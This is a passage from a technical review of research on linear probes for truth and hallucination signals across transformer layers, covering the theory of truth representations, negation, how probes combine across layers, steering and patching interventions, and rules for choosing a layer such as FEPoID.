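Earlier studies found that in many layers of large models, a hyperplane separates the representations of true statements from those of false ones, and sometimes the same hyperplane works for very different topics. This is surprising because language models are trained to predict text, not to classify it as true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that tracking truth helps with prediction, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If a text has just called the moon landing a hoax, "flat" becomes a more likely ending for "the Earth is".

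The test for this pattern used 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the event mentions had the label "certainly false". Two mentions from the same article both had this label 0.090% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This evidence is indirect because such labels normally record what an article says happened, and an accurate article can report that something did not happen.

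To study the effect in isolation, they trained small models on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that notices a false first pair should stop expecting the correct attribute in the second. With many possible attributes, this reduces its average prediction loss by

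H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

### How one layer computes the signal

The simplest version of the model has a single attention head that weights all tokens so far equally. It has no feed-forward block. A normalisation step then divides the hidden state by its length. Let e_x and e_y be the embeddings of a subject x and an attribute y, and let g(x) be the correct attribute for x. Each token also has an output direction u, which raises the model's score for that token. Training produces a value matrix W with roughly this structure:

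W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u_y

where g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The subject therefore contributes its correct attribute with a plus sign, and the attribute contributes itself with a minus sign.

Suppose all four coefficients are 1. For "France, Paris", the contributions cancel completely:

(−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0

For "France, Rome", four terms remain:

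(−France + Paris) + (Italy − Rome)

At the attribute token, attention averages the two contributions, which halves them. The hidden state also contains the attribute's own embedding and a vector for its position, each of length 1. If attention adds no further position terms, the hidden state's squared length is 1 + 1 = 2 for the true pair and 1 + 1 + 4/4 = 3 for the false one.

Normalisation turns this difference in length into a linear signal. Before normalisation, the position entry is 1 for both true and false pairs. Afterwards, it is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones, so a probe can separate them by applying a threshold of 0.64 to this one entry.

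Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate the true pairs from the false ones, because its score is a number for the subject plus a number for the attribute. The scores of "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same total as those of "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". The true pairs therefore can't both score above a threshold while the false pairs both score below it. A ReLU removed the same obstacle in the bowling example.

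The difference in length also helps with prediction. After a true pair, the length at the second subject is smaller. Dividing by it makes the output scores larger, so the model predicts the next attribute with more confidence.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 training batches, but the linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Probes on the embeddings, or on the state just before normalisation, did no better than always giving the most common answer. Small transformers of several depths, trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false, also memorised first and developed the linear signal later.

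The evidence from a pretrained model is less direct. In Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier tested on statements about the languages people speak was more than 95% accurate at every middle and late layer, and its accuracy peaked at layer 11 of 32. A statement's correct ending was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. That fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that Llama computes truth through the length of its hidden states. The researchers doubt that large models use exactly the same mechanism.

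Retrieval is also unusually easy in the small model, because each subject is one token with one attribute. In larger models, a comparison with a stored fact can start only after the retrieval steps that Geva and colleagues traced. When the fact is in the prompt, as in grounded generation, the comparison can start earlier.

### Negation

A mechanism that checks whether an attribute belongs to a subject gives the wrong answer for "Paris is not the capital of France", because the words match the stored fact even though the statement is false.

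| Statement | Truth | Match between subject and attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | +1 | +1 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | +1 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | +1 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements can't distinguish truth from a match. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is the truth value and another is twice the match value. The average true and false states differ by 2 in the first entry and 4 in the second, so a probe that weights the entries in proportion to these differences might compute truth + 4 × match. It scores the false statement about Paris at −1 + 4 = 3 and the true statement about Rome at 1 − 4 = −3, so it ranks every pair of negated sentences the wrong way round. Training on all four statements fixes this, because a match then has no overall correlation with truth.

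Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction can shift when statements contain negation, as Ravfogel and colleagues note. Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction. Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional probe reached an AUROC of 0.910 on supplied answers, compared with 0.952 for a probe on the full hidden state. Their data had no labels for negation, so the result is weak evidence on whether two dimensions are enough to handle it.

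Negation may be another reason why depth helps. Truth is the match value, with its sign reversed if the sentence contains "not", and no linear function of the match value and the presence of "not" can compute that. A network that first detects a match therefore needs further nonlinear computation to account for "not". A layer sweep on affirmative sentences would not reveal this step, because a layer that encodes only matches would score as well as one that encodes truth.

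### Why does the signal weaken near the output?

The usual explanation for the late decline, given by Bhatnagar and colleagues, is that the middle layers contain features related to the model's confidence, and the last few layers discard them because predicting the next token doesn't require them.

The transformer architecture makes this rise and fall plausible. Any later token can read a middle-layer state through attention in the next layer, so information there can be useful in many ways. Only the final matrix reads the last layer's state, which it converts into token scores. Training therefore doesn't reward preserving information in that state unless it affects the next token.

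*CHAIR* (2025) shows where the conversion to token scores happens. It scored the reference answers to three TruthfulQA questions using vocabulary predictions read from each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores stayed almost flat until about the middle of the network. From layer 24 on, scores for truthful answers rose by 6 to 8 points per layer and those for hallucinated answers by 2 to 4. Probes on Llama models of this size usually do best between layers 11 and 17, where these scores have barely begun to move, so the directions they use there apparently have little immediate effect on the predicted words.

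The upper layers processed truthful and hallucinated answers differently, so some information about truth reached the output. This suggests that "discard" is too strong a word, although three questions are a very small sample. In Ravfogel and colleagues' theory, models learn to represent truth because it improves prediction, which conflicts with the claim that prediction doesn't need this information. Both could be right if the middle layers use the signal to adjust the token scores and the last layers keep only the result.

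The explanation remains a hypothesis. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared middle layers with the last one, which shows that a decline exists but not what causes it. If the last layers erase the signal, no probe should be able to recover it there. If they only change its form, a nonlinear probe might. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Before the answer, Derogar Odolou and colleagues' nonlinear probes did as well at the last layer as at the best one, although linear probes at the last layer did much worse. The signal was still there.
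- On supplied answers, Lee and colleagues found no such recovery. In instruction-tuned models, a linear probe scored 0.921 at the last layer and 0.957 at the best layer, while a nonlinear one scored 0.908 and 0.950.

Some of the decline comes from how researchers train the probes. Lee and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.935 at the best layer and 0.889 at the last, a gap of 0.046. Stronger regularisation, which keeps the probe's weights smaller, reduced the gap to 0.036.

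The decline is also fairly small. In Lee and colleagues' base models, the last layer scored 0.918 on average and the best layer 0.952, so the last layer kept 92% of the best layer's gain over chance. The decline doesn't occur everywhere, either. Llama-3-8B stayed above 95% accuracy through its last layers on the language statements, and CH-Wang and colleagues' probes for news summaries performed best in the last layer. An explanation based only on the model's architecture would have to account for these exceptions.

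### Do early and middle layers carry the same signal?

If layers 4 and 15 carried the same signal, combining them would help little, and a probe trained at one might also work at the other. CH-Wang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured the effect of combining layers, as did Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *HalluTracer*. The HalluTracer detector uses one attention head from each layer, at the last prompt token. A linear probe scores each head's output, and the detector averages the scores over all layers.

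| Study | Combined | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Probes from all 40 layers | Best single layer | 0.01–0.02 F1, not significant |
| Lee and colleagues | Probes from the five best layers | Best single layer | 0.0004–0.0086 AUROC |
| Guo and colleagues | One head from every layer | Best single head | 0.003–0.245 AUROC |

Guo and colleagues explain their gains by saying that the signals in different layers are only weakly correlated, so averaging cancels each layer's noise. That seems to contradict the other two studies, but their own measurements show a large overlap between layers. They split the score of example i at layer ℓ into three parts:

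score = (class average at layer ℓ) + a_i + r_(i,ℓ)

Here a_i is how far the example lies from its class average across all layers, and r_(i,ℓ) is the remainder specific to that layer. In three models, a_i accounted for 62% to 64% of the variation within a class. Only the remainders were weakly correlated, at 0.19 to 0.29 between neighbouring layers and about zero between layers eight apart. Each example's remainders sum to zero across layers by construction, so their average correlation cannot be strongly positive.

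Two distant layers' full scores therefore have a correlation of about 0.62. An example that misleads one layer tends to mislead the others too. Averaging m equally good layers with correlation c multiplies the gap between the classes, in standard deviations, by

1 / √(c + (1 − c) / m)

On the HaluEval2 benchmark, the best single head of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.822. Averaging the scores of 32 equally good layers would give almost perfect detection if the scores were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.62, averaging would increase the separation between the two classes, relative to the noise, by a factor of only 1.26, giving an AUROC of 0.88. The actual average had an AUROC of 0.839, presumably because most layers were weaker than the best head.

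Guo and colleagues also report that the probe directions of neighbouring layers are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.05 to 0.09. Random directions in 128 dimensions would give about 0.07. These cosines don't show whether a signal changes with depth, because the directions belong to different attention heads, each with its own coordinate system. Two heads could contain the same information and still produce unrelated directions.

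A better test would train a probe on the residual stream at layer 4 and apply it at layer 15 without retraining. If it still detected hallucinations, that would be good evidence that the two layers share a signal, but a failure would be harder to interpret because later layers might represent the same information along a different direction.

Most of the difference between the three studies probably comes from what they combined. A single head outputs 128 numbers, so other heads can add information that its probe lacks. Lee and colleagues' probes read the whole residual stream, about 4,000 numbers that already include what earlier layers added. Their five layers were also usually next to each other, so averaging could add even less.

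On a benchmark of agent tasks, averaging across layers raised Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC from 0.704 to 0.949, which is more than the measured correlation between layers would allow. With a correlation of 0.62, even an unlimited number of equally good layers would reach only 0.75. Layers may be less correlated on these tasks, since Guo and colleagues measured the correlation on HaluEval2. The single-layer baselines may also be too weak. For the same model, a probe on a full hidden state scored only 0.541 on simple true and false statements, although a probe on one attention head scored 0.970, which suggests that the full-state probe used a badly chosen layer or had a problem in training.

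These results don't settle whether the signal at layer 4 is the same as the one at layer 15. Lee and colleagues left the early layers out of their five-layer averages. Averaging the probes from all layers gave an AUROC of 0.944, below the best single layer's 0.952, but weak early probes could lower the average whether they carried the same signal or a different one. Guo and colleagues report that probes in the first three layers performed near chance. CH-Wang and colleagues' small gain from combining all layers is also inconclusive.

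Combining layers can make detection worse even when the layers contain different information. Lee and colleagues also trained one probe on the joined hidden states of an early, a middle and a late layer. It scored 0.870, while a probe on the middle layer alone scored 0.941. The joined vector gave the probe more information but also made overfitting easier.

### A difference between two averages

Lee and colleagues also examined what a probe uses within a single layer. They computed the mean shift δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers and μ₀ is the average for the correct ones. Their single-number probe showed that a hidden state's position along δ accounts for most of the detectable signal. When they removed that direction from every hidden state, a probe on what remained scored 0.499.

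They take this as evidence that the direction is necessary, but for a logistic regression the result is almost guaranteed. Training starts from weights w = 0 and changes them only if doing so reduces the loss. With n₁ hallucinated and n₀ correct examples, and the intercept set to match their proportions, the direction of steepest improvement is

(n₀ n₁ / n) × (μ₁ − μ₀), where n = n₀ + n₁

Once δ is removed, the two averages are equal and this expression is zero. The loss has no other minimum, so the probe learns nothing. The same would happen with any two classes, including long and short answers. The test rules out only a linear probe that works without a difference in averages, which was never possible.

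Removing δ destroys the signal, even though δ alone reaches only 0.834 and the full probe reaches 0.952. This can happen when the other directions help the probe only by cancelling noise along δ. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 0.7 + n for hallucinated answers and −0.7 + n for correct ones, where n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A second entry contains only n. The first entry alone has an AUROC of 0.84. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise and separates the classes perfectly. Removing the first entry leaves only n, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is hallucinated.

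The other directions can therefore help a probe even if the classes don't differ along them. To use them, the probe has to estimate how thousands of entries vary together. Lee and colleagues tried a standard method that limits the error in this estimate. It scored 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

This geometry explains why a linear probe is enough. If both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ and differ only in their averages, the log-odds of hallucination are

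log [p / (1 − p)] = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

which is exactly the form of a logistic regression, so no more complicated classifier could do better. The real distributions were not normal, but the two classes spread out in very similar ways. A neural network with 256 hidden units never differed from the linear probe by more than 0.002 AUROC in the nine combinations of model and dataset.

A difference in averages doesn't show what the signal means, because any feature that is more common in hallucinated answers shifts their average, whether it is falsehood, an unusual phrase or a particular writing style. Lee and colleagues ruled out length as the main cause. Length alone had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, and removing its effect changed the probes' scores by at most 0.003.

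The meaning also seems to depend on the dataset. The mean shifts of different datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different topics. Lee and colleagues conclude that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But both halves of TruthfulQA could share the benchmark's style of writing and labelling, so a dataset-specific shortcut would produce the same pattern.

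The most important check used answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated itself. On supplied answers to TruthfulQA questions, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.943. But the mean shift from those supplied answers ranked 817 generated answers, 370 of them hallucinated, with an AUROC of only 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The mean shift of the generated answers pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine of −0.095 between the two. The direction that separates the benchmark's supplied right and wrong answers was therefore useless for detecting the model's own mistakes, even on the same benchmark.

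## Does the model act on the signal that probes read?

A probe can separate correct from hallucinated answers by using a difference that the model's later layers ignore. Suppose correct answers have the hidden state (1, 1), hallucinated answers have (−1, −1), and the later layers use only the first number to choose the next word. A probe on the second number classifies every answer correctly. Changing a hallucinated state from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1) flips the probe's classification but doesn't change the output. To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change that signal in the hidden state and check whether the output changes.

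There are three common ways to do this. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v, and removal deletes whatever lies along it (here v has length 1):

steering: h′ = h + αv

removal: h′ = h − (v·h)v

Activation patching replaces the whole hidden state at one layer and position with the state from another run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If inserting a hidden state from "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that state contained information that distinguishes the two prompts. Because the patch replaces the whole state, it can't isolate the effect of a probe's direction. Patching can also create combinations of states that never occur in normal use (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

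Removing a signal can fail to show that the model uses it, because later layers may recompute it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which later layers restored a removed hallucination direction within two or three steps.

### Steering that corrected nothing

*Detection Without Correction* tested steering on the same seven models that it probed. The steering direction was the difference between the average hidden states before hallucinated and correct trivia answers. The researchers added it at the last prompt token, in the layer where the probe worked best, at strengths of ±1, ±2 and ±3 standard deviations. No wrong answers became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Steering at the last layer also corrected none.

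The paper offers two explanations. The direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or steering at one layer and one position may be the wrong kind of intervention. The paper did not test steering at several positions or at several layers together.

The experiment adds the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain the answer to any particular one. It could help a model that has stored both Yangon and Naypyidaw as candidates for the capital of Myanmar, but not one that never learned the capital. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the trivia questions correctly, so it had probably not stored most of the other answers. The best response to those questions would be "I don't know", which this study would count as a failure.

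The signal was also weak. The best AUROC at the last prompt token was only 0.66, and Pythia-160M had no signal to test.

The exact zero is a little suspicious because the paper reports it even when the model samples its answers at random, and sampling a second answer normally fixes a few errors without any steering. The added vector may have had no effect, with a fixed random seed reproducing the original answers. The paper doesn't report how many outputs changed or whether its steering code could alter some other behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that the model doesn't act on the signal.

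### Medical questions

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared targeted interventions with random ones in three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B, using four sets of medical questions. Their probes read the feed-forward neurons of one layer, and the best layers were between 10 and 17 of 32. They then steered the neurons that contributed most, or steered along either the main axis of variation or the difference between the two classes' averages.

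Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096, includes zero. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls. Some of those comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated examples.

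Random neurons are an unusual control here because they also carry the signal. In BioMistral, probes on 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best probe. The size of the shift is more informative, and it was tiny for both groups.

Much of what the probes detected may also have been the kind of question. Meditron hallucinated on 5% of the questions in one dataset and 74% in another, so a probe could predict hallucination fairly well just by recognising the dataset. The third column below gives the AUROC of a detector that uses only the dataset, calculated from the paper's counts of hallucinated answers.

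| Model | Probe, all datasets together | Recognising the dataset only | Probe within single datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66–0.95 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.94 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79–0.97 |

Steering along a direction that mostly identifies the dataset is unlikely to correct answers. The failure of steering in Llama is stronger evidence that the model does not act on the signal, because Llama's probes worked well within every dataset.

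Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, avoided the problem of missing facts by focusing on wrong answers to medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B could evidently answer correctly. The model answered each question ten times, and these were the questions it got right at least six times.

None of 29 steering settings reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, and the same code could also steer the model's tendency to refuse requests. These effects show that the steering worked, which makes the null result much more convincing than the one in *Detection Without Correction*.

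Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. So the later layers depend on something along this direction. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs for correct answers, so steering along it to prevent errors also disrupts correct answers. A small neural network trained to edit the hidden state raised accuracy by 2.8 points, which suggests that a more selective change can help a little.

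The signal was modest here too. The probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% from always choosing the more common class.

### Interventions that changed the output

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) found a large effect in *A Single Direction of Truth*. They trained a linear probe to detect sentences that a news article does not support, then added the probe's direction at layer 10 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B as the model began a summary. They generated 128 summaries at each steering strength, and GPT-4.1 judged them.

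| Strength | Summaries with hallucinations | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | Below 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

With 128 summaries per setting, a difference of 51 percentage points is too large to be chance. But a summary that keeps repeating a phrase makes few new claims, so the model has fewer chances to hallucinate. The direction may therefore control how much new material the model writes. When the researchers ran a similar probe from Gemma-2-9B on a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages consistently contained repetition. The paper also reports no results for random directions of the same strength, and a push of 60 units in any direction might disturb the model's writing.

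The intervention by Lee and colleagues had better controls and a much smaller effect. They shifted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 18 of 28 along the difference between the average hallucinated and average correct answer. They then measured accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, where the model should give the true answer the highest probability. Accuracy was about 33% and varied by 5.8 percentage points over the range of shift strengths. Shifting away from hallucination gave higher accuracy than all ten random directions, and shifting toward it gave lower accuracy than all ten.

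A literal reading of the paper's formulas would reverse this result. They define the direction as hallucinated minus correct, so adding a positive multiple of it should move a state toward hallucination, but the paper describes the state as moving away. The researchers presumably flipped the sign for this experiment.

On this dataset, the probe's full set of weights was the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.943 compared with 0.815 for the difference in averages. But steering along the probe's weights had an irregular effect, weaker than that of steering along the difference in averages. That makes sense if many of the weights serve to cancel noise, because such weights improve detection without pointing to anything that the later layers use.

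The direction and the test both come from TruthfulQA, so the score could rise even if the direction only captures how the benchmark words its true answers. The test also has the model choose among supplied answers instead of writing its own, and this kind of direction failed to detect the model's own errors in Lee and colleagues' pilot.

Steering a model along a probed direction can raise accuracy without improving how the model uses its input. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), a model that answers questions about images was poor at judging vertical position, although a probe could read it from the hidden states. Adjusting those states along the probed direction raised accuracy from 58.5% to 79%. The same adjustment raised accuracy by 19.1 points when the researchers replaced the image with a blank one, so nearly all of the gain came from changing the model's default answers. A similar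 test for summaries would give the model the wrong article. If steering reduces unsupported claims just as much in that case, it has not improved the model's use of the source.

### Comparing the interventions

| Study | Model | Layer changed | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detection Without Correction* | Seven models, up to 7B | Best probe layer; last layer | Wrong trivia answers that became right | None |
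| Vankadaru and colleagues | Four models, 7–8B | Best probe layer, 10–17 of 32 | Correctness of medical answers | No clear advantage over controls |
| Liu | Llama-3.1-8B | Mostly middle layers of 32 | Accuracy on medical exam questions | No reliable gain from steering; loss from removal |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 10 of 26 | Hallucinations in written summaries | 35% to 86%, with a large change in repetition |
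| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | Choice among supplied answers | Range of 5.8 points |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two clear effects came from measures that didn't require the model to produce a missing fact. The studies that required a correct answer found little or no benefit. Correcting a trivia answer requires one particular fact, whereas raising the hallucination rate is easy because there are many ways to write something false. A summary can also become more faithful by leaving out a claim, and a multiple-choice score can improve through a small change in how the model ranks two answers.

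### Early commitment in an audio model

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which a wrong answer first appears in Qwen3-Omni, which processes sound and text in a shared 48-layer network. They used the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post. This method applies the model's final matrix to each layer's hidden states to show which words rank highest.

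The experiment used 73 clips that the model understood correctly from the sound but not from its own written caption. For a recording of a roar, for example, the model answered "lion" from the audio and "wolf" from the caption. In the runs with captions, the wrong concept took over at a median relative depth of 0.12. It had taken over by a depth of 0.2 in 59% of cases, and it usually persisted in later layers.

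These runs contained no audio, so they show that the words of an eventual wrong answer can become readable in early layers when this network processes text. But the captions lacked the decisive detail, so the model had to guess from what remained. A text model that misreads a complete source could fail at a different depth.

The early readings are also the least reliable. Fan and colleagues call them noisy and base their main claims on the middle layers. The prompt listed the answer options, so an early reading of "wolf" may partly reflect the word in the prompt. In a separate test on the first third of the network, the team could read the correct option almost as often with silence (38%) as with the real recording (41%), so most of that early signal came from the text of the question.

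An early takeover also doesn't show that the early layers decided the answer. Fan and colleagues ran a patching test in which restoring the audio information in the early or middle layers recovered correct answers, but restoring it in the last fifth of the layers did not. That test concerned the use of sound, and nobody replaced the early "wolf" state in a caption run to see whether the answer changed. Correct answers begin to emerge at a similar depth too, so the timing alone can't identify an error.

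### Early and middle layers on the same examples

Akarlar came closest to comparing depths directly. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 61 prompts 20 times each, and 27 of the prompts produced both correct and hallucinated answers. For eight of these, Akarlar took a hidden state from a correct run and inserted it into a hallucinated run of the same prompt just after the first generated token, then did the reverse. Akarlar ran 24 trials in each direction at each of the 28 layers.

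The paper reports that corruption is much easier than correction. Patching in a hallucinated state ruined up to 87.5% of correct runs, while patching in a correct state fixed at most 33.3% of hallucinated ones. The paper compares both figures with how often the model answers correctly without a patch, but the corruption figure should be compared with how often it hallucinates without one, which may be high on these prompts. Pooling the trials from all 28 layers also gives a different result.

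| Inserted state | Final answer correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state into a hallucinated run | 15.9% | 67.3% | 16.8% |
| Hallucinated state into a correct run | 15.5% | 68.0% | 16.5% |

The final answers were practically the same whichever state Akarlar inserted, so on average the patch seems to have had no effect beyond letting the model sample again. The 33.3% correction rate at layer 24 is consistent with this, because if the true rate were 16% at every layer, at least one of 28 layers would reach 33% about half the time. The 25% rates at layers 0, 6 and 11 are even less surprising. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) also patched single layers from correct runs into incorrect ones and found no layer or group of layers that restored the correct word.

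*Actionable Hallucination Detection* found a strong effect of depth on a detector's verdict, rather than on the answer. It replaced the hidden state of the final token in a grounded example with one from an ungrounded example. This hardly affected the verdict at layers 0 to 20, but at later layers the detector reported an ungrounded output in up to 96% of cases. The early layers may still have contained a signal at other tokens. After an early patch, the remaining layers could also use attention to retrieve information from the original text and undo the change.

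If early probes mainly detect an error that is already in the text, the model may have little to act on. Changing the signal after the model has wrongly written "1978" can't change that year, although it could affect whether the next sentence repeats or corrects it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) replaced a corrupted value in the earlier text. This reduced the share of cases the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't improve by nearly as much.

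The other two explanations would also explain why steering fails. Steering along a direction for length or vocabulary should change an answer's style, and steering along a direction for unfamiliar names might make the model more or less willing to guess, but neither would supply a fact. The existing interventions therefore don't decide between the explanations. Most of them also changed layers well beyond the depth where CH-Wang and colleagues found their early signal. Liu's earliest steering was at layer 5 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy in that model changed by less than one point in all nine settings between layers 5 and 18, but Liu did not design these settings to compare early and middle layers.

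The missing experiment would steer one model in the same way at two layers, such as 4 and 15, on the same examples. It would use questions that the model sometimes answers correctly, and steer before the answer begins. The norm of the hidden state usually grows with depth, so the steering vector's norm should be a fixed fraction of the hidden state's norm at that layer, with random vectors of the same norm as a control. The researchers would record correct answers, refusals, answer length and repetition separately. If steering at layer 4 changed only length or repetition, while steering at layer 15 also changed correctness, the early probe would probably be reading a surface feature. More refusals without more correct answers would fit a signal of how familiar the question is. If steering at either layer improved correctness on the same questions, that would be the first good evidence that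 the model acts on a truth-related signal at layer 4.

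## Which layer should a detector use, and does stopping early save computation?

A detector can use any signal that a probe can read, even if the model doesn't act on it. The choice of layer therefore depends only on accuracy and computation.

### Fixed layers and cross-validation

The simplest rule is to read every model at the same relative depth. Lee and colleagues tested several such rules on supplied answers, averaging AUROCs over three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

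| Layer | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogues | FaithDial dialogues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Random | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Best | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The middle layer achieves 98% of the best layer's gain over chance, so it is a good default. A quarter of the way up, the figure is 96% on both dialogue datasets but only 81% on TruthfulQA. The dialogue replies come with a source text, which may be why fewer layers are enough. A shortcut in the dialogue data could also explain the difference.

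A depth that suits one model can be wrong for another. Hussain and Kantarcioglu read hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the network's depth, which worked well in an 80-layer Llama. In a 32-layer Llama, the same percentages start at layer 19, past the layers where Aiersilan's probes peaked.

Developers can choose a layer by cross-validation on labelled data. They split the examples into, say, five parts, train a probe for each layer on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. They then pick the layer with the highest average AUROC. One forward pass per example yields the hidden states of every layer, so only the small probes need repeated training. Scoring all layers on 5,000 examples took Lee and colleagues about 30 seconds. Comparing layers takes more computation with a detector like that of Bhatnagar and colleagues, who had to train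 a separate small transformer for each layer.

How well the chosen layer works depends on the validation data. Von Klinski and colleagues' lie detectors at layers 4 and 5 had the best validation scores but were near chance on most of the harder tests.

### Choosing a layer without labels

Wang and colleagues proposed a label-free rule for choosing the layer, called the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID). The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe where they lie. Points along a curled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the wire is in three-dimensional space.

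The first step is to estimate this number at each layer from distances between hidden states, one per example. For each example, the method finds the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second-nearest, and computes

μ = r₂ / r₁

The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius. If the points have roughly even density, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second-nearest one. The chance that μ exceeds some number m is then

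P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

On a line, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest in half of all cases. In ten dimensions, this happens in about one case in a thousand. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension. For example, if half the ratios exceed 1.07, then 1.07^(−d) = 0.5 and d is about 10. The actual method fits a straight line to all the ratios on a logarithmic scale.

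The second step discards false peaks. Starting from the lowest layer, the method looks a fixed number of layers ahead of each local peak. It rejects the peak if the dimension rises without interruption through that window and ends above the peak. The third step takes the first remaining peak, or the lowest peak if none remains.

Here is an invented example with a window of three layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
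|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 16 |

Layer 2 is a peak with dimension 8, but the method rejects it because the dimensions of the next three layers (7, 8, 9) keep rising and end above 8. The three layers after the peak at layer 7 have dimensions 13, 12 and 16. The fall from 13 to 12 interrupts the rise, so the method selects layer 7, even though layer 10 has a higher dimension.

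Wang and colleagues mostly used a window of seven layers. A single dip in those seven layers is enough to save a false peak, but they report that the results depend little on the window's length.

Wang and colleagues prefer the first peak in dimension because they hypothesize that it reflects abstract meaning, while a second, often higher peak near the output reflects details of wording that return as the model prepares the next token. They support this by showing that probes for news topics and other categories of meaning also do best at or near the selected layer. But they compared that layer only with layers up to three away, so the test provides little evidence about the second peak.

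### Four hypotheses and their selection rules

Wang and colleagues derived at least one layer-selection rule from each of four hypotheses about why middle layers do well. The table gives the AUROC of a small neural network trained at the layer each rule selected, averaged over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets.

| Hypothesis: middle layers… | Select the layer with… | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries, Mistral-7B |
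|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contain rich and varied meaning | hidden states spread over the most directions | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| contain features suited to the task | the lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| | the largest gradient relative to the probe's weights | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| | the most consistent gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |
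| compress redundant information | the straightest path from token to token | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| have a high information capacity | the highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| | the first effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

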